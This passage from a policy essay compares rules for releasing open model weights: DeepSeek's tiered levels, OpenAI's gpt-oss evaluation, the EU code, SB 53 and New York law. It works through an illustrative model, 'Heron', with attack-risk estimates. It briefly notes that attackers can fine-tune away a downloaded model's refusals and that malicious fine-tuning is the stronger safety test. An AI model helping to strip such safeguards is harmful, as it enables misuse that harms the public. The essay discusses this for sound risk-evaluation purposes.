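However, removing the filters is a weaker test than malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss. A downloaded model without filters may still refuse dangerous requests because of its training, until someone trains the refusals away. To learn what a determined attacker could do with its weights, DeepSeek needs to try malicious fine-tuning as well.

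The policy's other weakness is that outsiders can't check the most important judgement. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert opinion, and it gives no numerical limits. It only has to record the margin for an L3 model in internal documents. The ethics committee has at least seven members, and the people who evaluate models must work separately from those who manage releases. That should make it harder for a product team to release a model without proper scrutiny, but the committee is part of the company. DeepSeek promises that each model's documentation will list the risks it evaluated and explain why it published the model, so outsiders will at least be able to criticise its stated reasons.

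### When each release adds only a little

DeepSeek's levels and OpenAI's gpt-oss decision depend heavily on marginal risk, or how much a release adds to existing dangers. If an equally capable model is already available for download, withholding a second one would barely inconvenience an attacker, but it would deprive researchers, small companies and anyone who wants to keep their data on their own machines of a useful option. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues therefore argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that studies of misuse should compare a model with existing tools. They found that many of the studies cited as evidence against open models hadn't done so.

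Özcan and colleagues object that such comparisons are "based on a moving target". If each release makes a catastrophe 10% more likely than it was before, ten releases make it about 2.6 times as likely (1.1¹⁰). Within weeks of the release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable safety evaluations.

DeepSeek's rules have this problem. Suppose the strongest downloadable model scores 60 on a test of dangerous biology, the leading closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek has a model that scores 65. It is L2, so DeepSeek needs the committee's approval to publish it. If a rival then publishes a model that scores 66, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 and the standard procedures are enough, even though the model is no less dangerous than before. Similarly, a model that scores 82 would be L3 but could become L2 once a closed competitor reaches 90.

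The red lines are meant to keep danger from rising steadily, because they mark a level that doesn't depend on rivals' models. But the red-line analysis is required only for L2 and L3. If one careless developer published a model beyond the red lines, other developers could then release slightly weaker models as L1.

A better rule would measure each model against both today's tools and a fixed starting point, such as what a person could do with a search engine. SB 53 does something similar by excluding from its definition of catastrophic risk information that people can easily find elsewhere, but only if the other source isn't an AI model. A developer therefore can't discount a danger because a rival's model has already created it. But a fixed starting point can also block a release that would add no risk beyond what existing tools already pose. Using both measurements would at least show when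 many small increases in risk had added up, and a regulator could then limit the total. A single developer can't do that, just as it can't escape the race that Anthropic cited when it made pausing conditional on its lead.

### One model under seven rules

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of its model, Heron. The developer's experts estimate the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 50 people.

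| Tools available to attackers | Attacks per 100,000 years |
|---|---|
| No AI models | 20 |
| The strongest model already available for download | 30 |
| The same, plus Heron on a website with filters | 31 |
| The same, plus Heron's weights | 33 |

The figure would rise to 40 if somebody stole the leading closed models. The experts admit that any of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of three.

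| Rule | May the developer publish Heron's weights? |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 20 in 100,000 on the risk from AI | Yes, unless the limit must allow for error |
| Comparison with existing models, as for gpt-oss | Probably |
| Reduction as far as reasonably practicable | It depends on how many people an attack could kill |
| EU code | It depends on the developer's own criteria |
| New York's 2025 bill | Unclear until a court decides |
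| SB 53 and New York's final law | Yes, if its published framework allows it |
| DeepSeek's policy | Only after the L2 review |

The fixed limit borrows HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 people, which is 20 in 100,000 years. AI accounts for 13 attacks in that period (33 minus the 20 expected without AI), which is within the limit. If the true figure is three times as high, it is 39, nearly double the limit, so a regulator who required a margin for that error would refuse approval. The comparison used for gpt-oss counts only the three attacks that the new model adds to the 30 expected with existing models, and a 10% increase might not seem "substantial".

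Applying the "reasonably practicable" test means comparing offering Heron for download with hosting it behind filters, which would prevent 2 attacks per 100,000 years. If each attack would kill 1,000 people, hosting saves 0.02 lives a year, worth £40,000 at £2 million per life. Even ten times that amount is probably less than downloads are worth to their users. If an attack could start a pandemic that kills 10 million people, hosting saves 200 lives a year, worth £400 million, and the developer should keep the weights private. The result depends on how many people the worst attack could kill, which is the number the experts know least about. A court applying New York's original bill would probably have had to do much the same calculation.

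Under the EU code, the developer might have promised to stop if a model doubled the risk compared with a world without AI, and set the trigger at 1.8 times to leave a margin. Heron multiplies the risk by 1.65, so it passes. A company that had set its trigger at 1.5 times would have to hold the same model back. In California, either company could publish Heron after disclosing its assessment, as long as it followed its own framework.

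The rules now in force let Heron's developer choose the level of danger at which it must stop. The EU has the strongest means of challenging that choice, because the Commission can demand changes or a recall. But a recall would not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded, so the Commission would have to object before the release.
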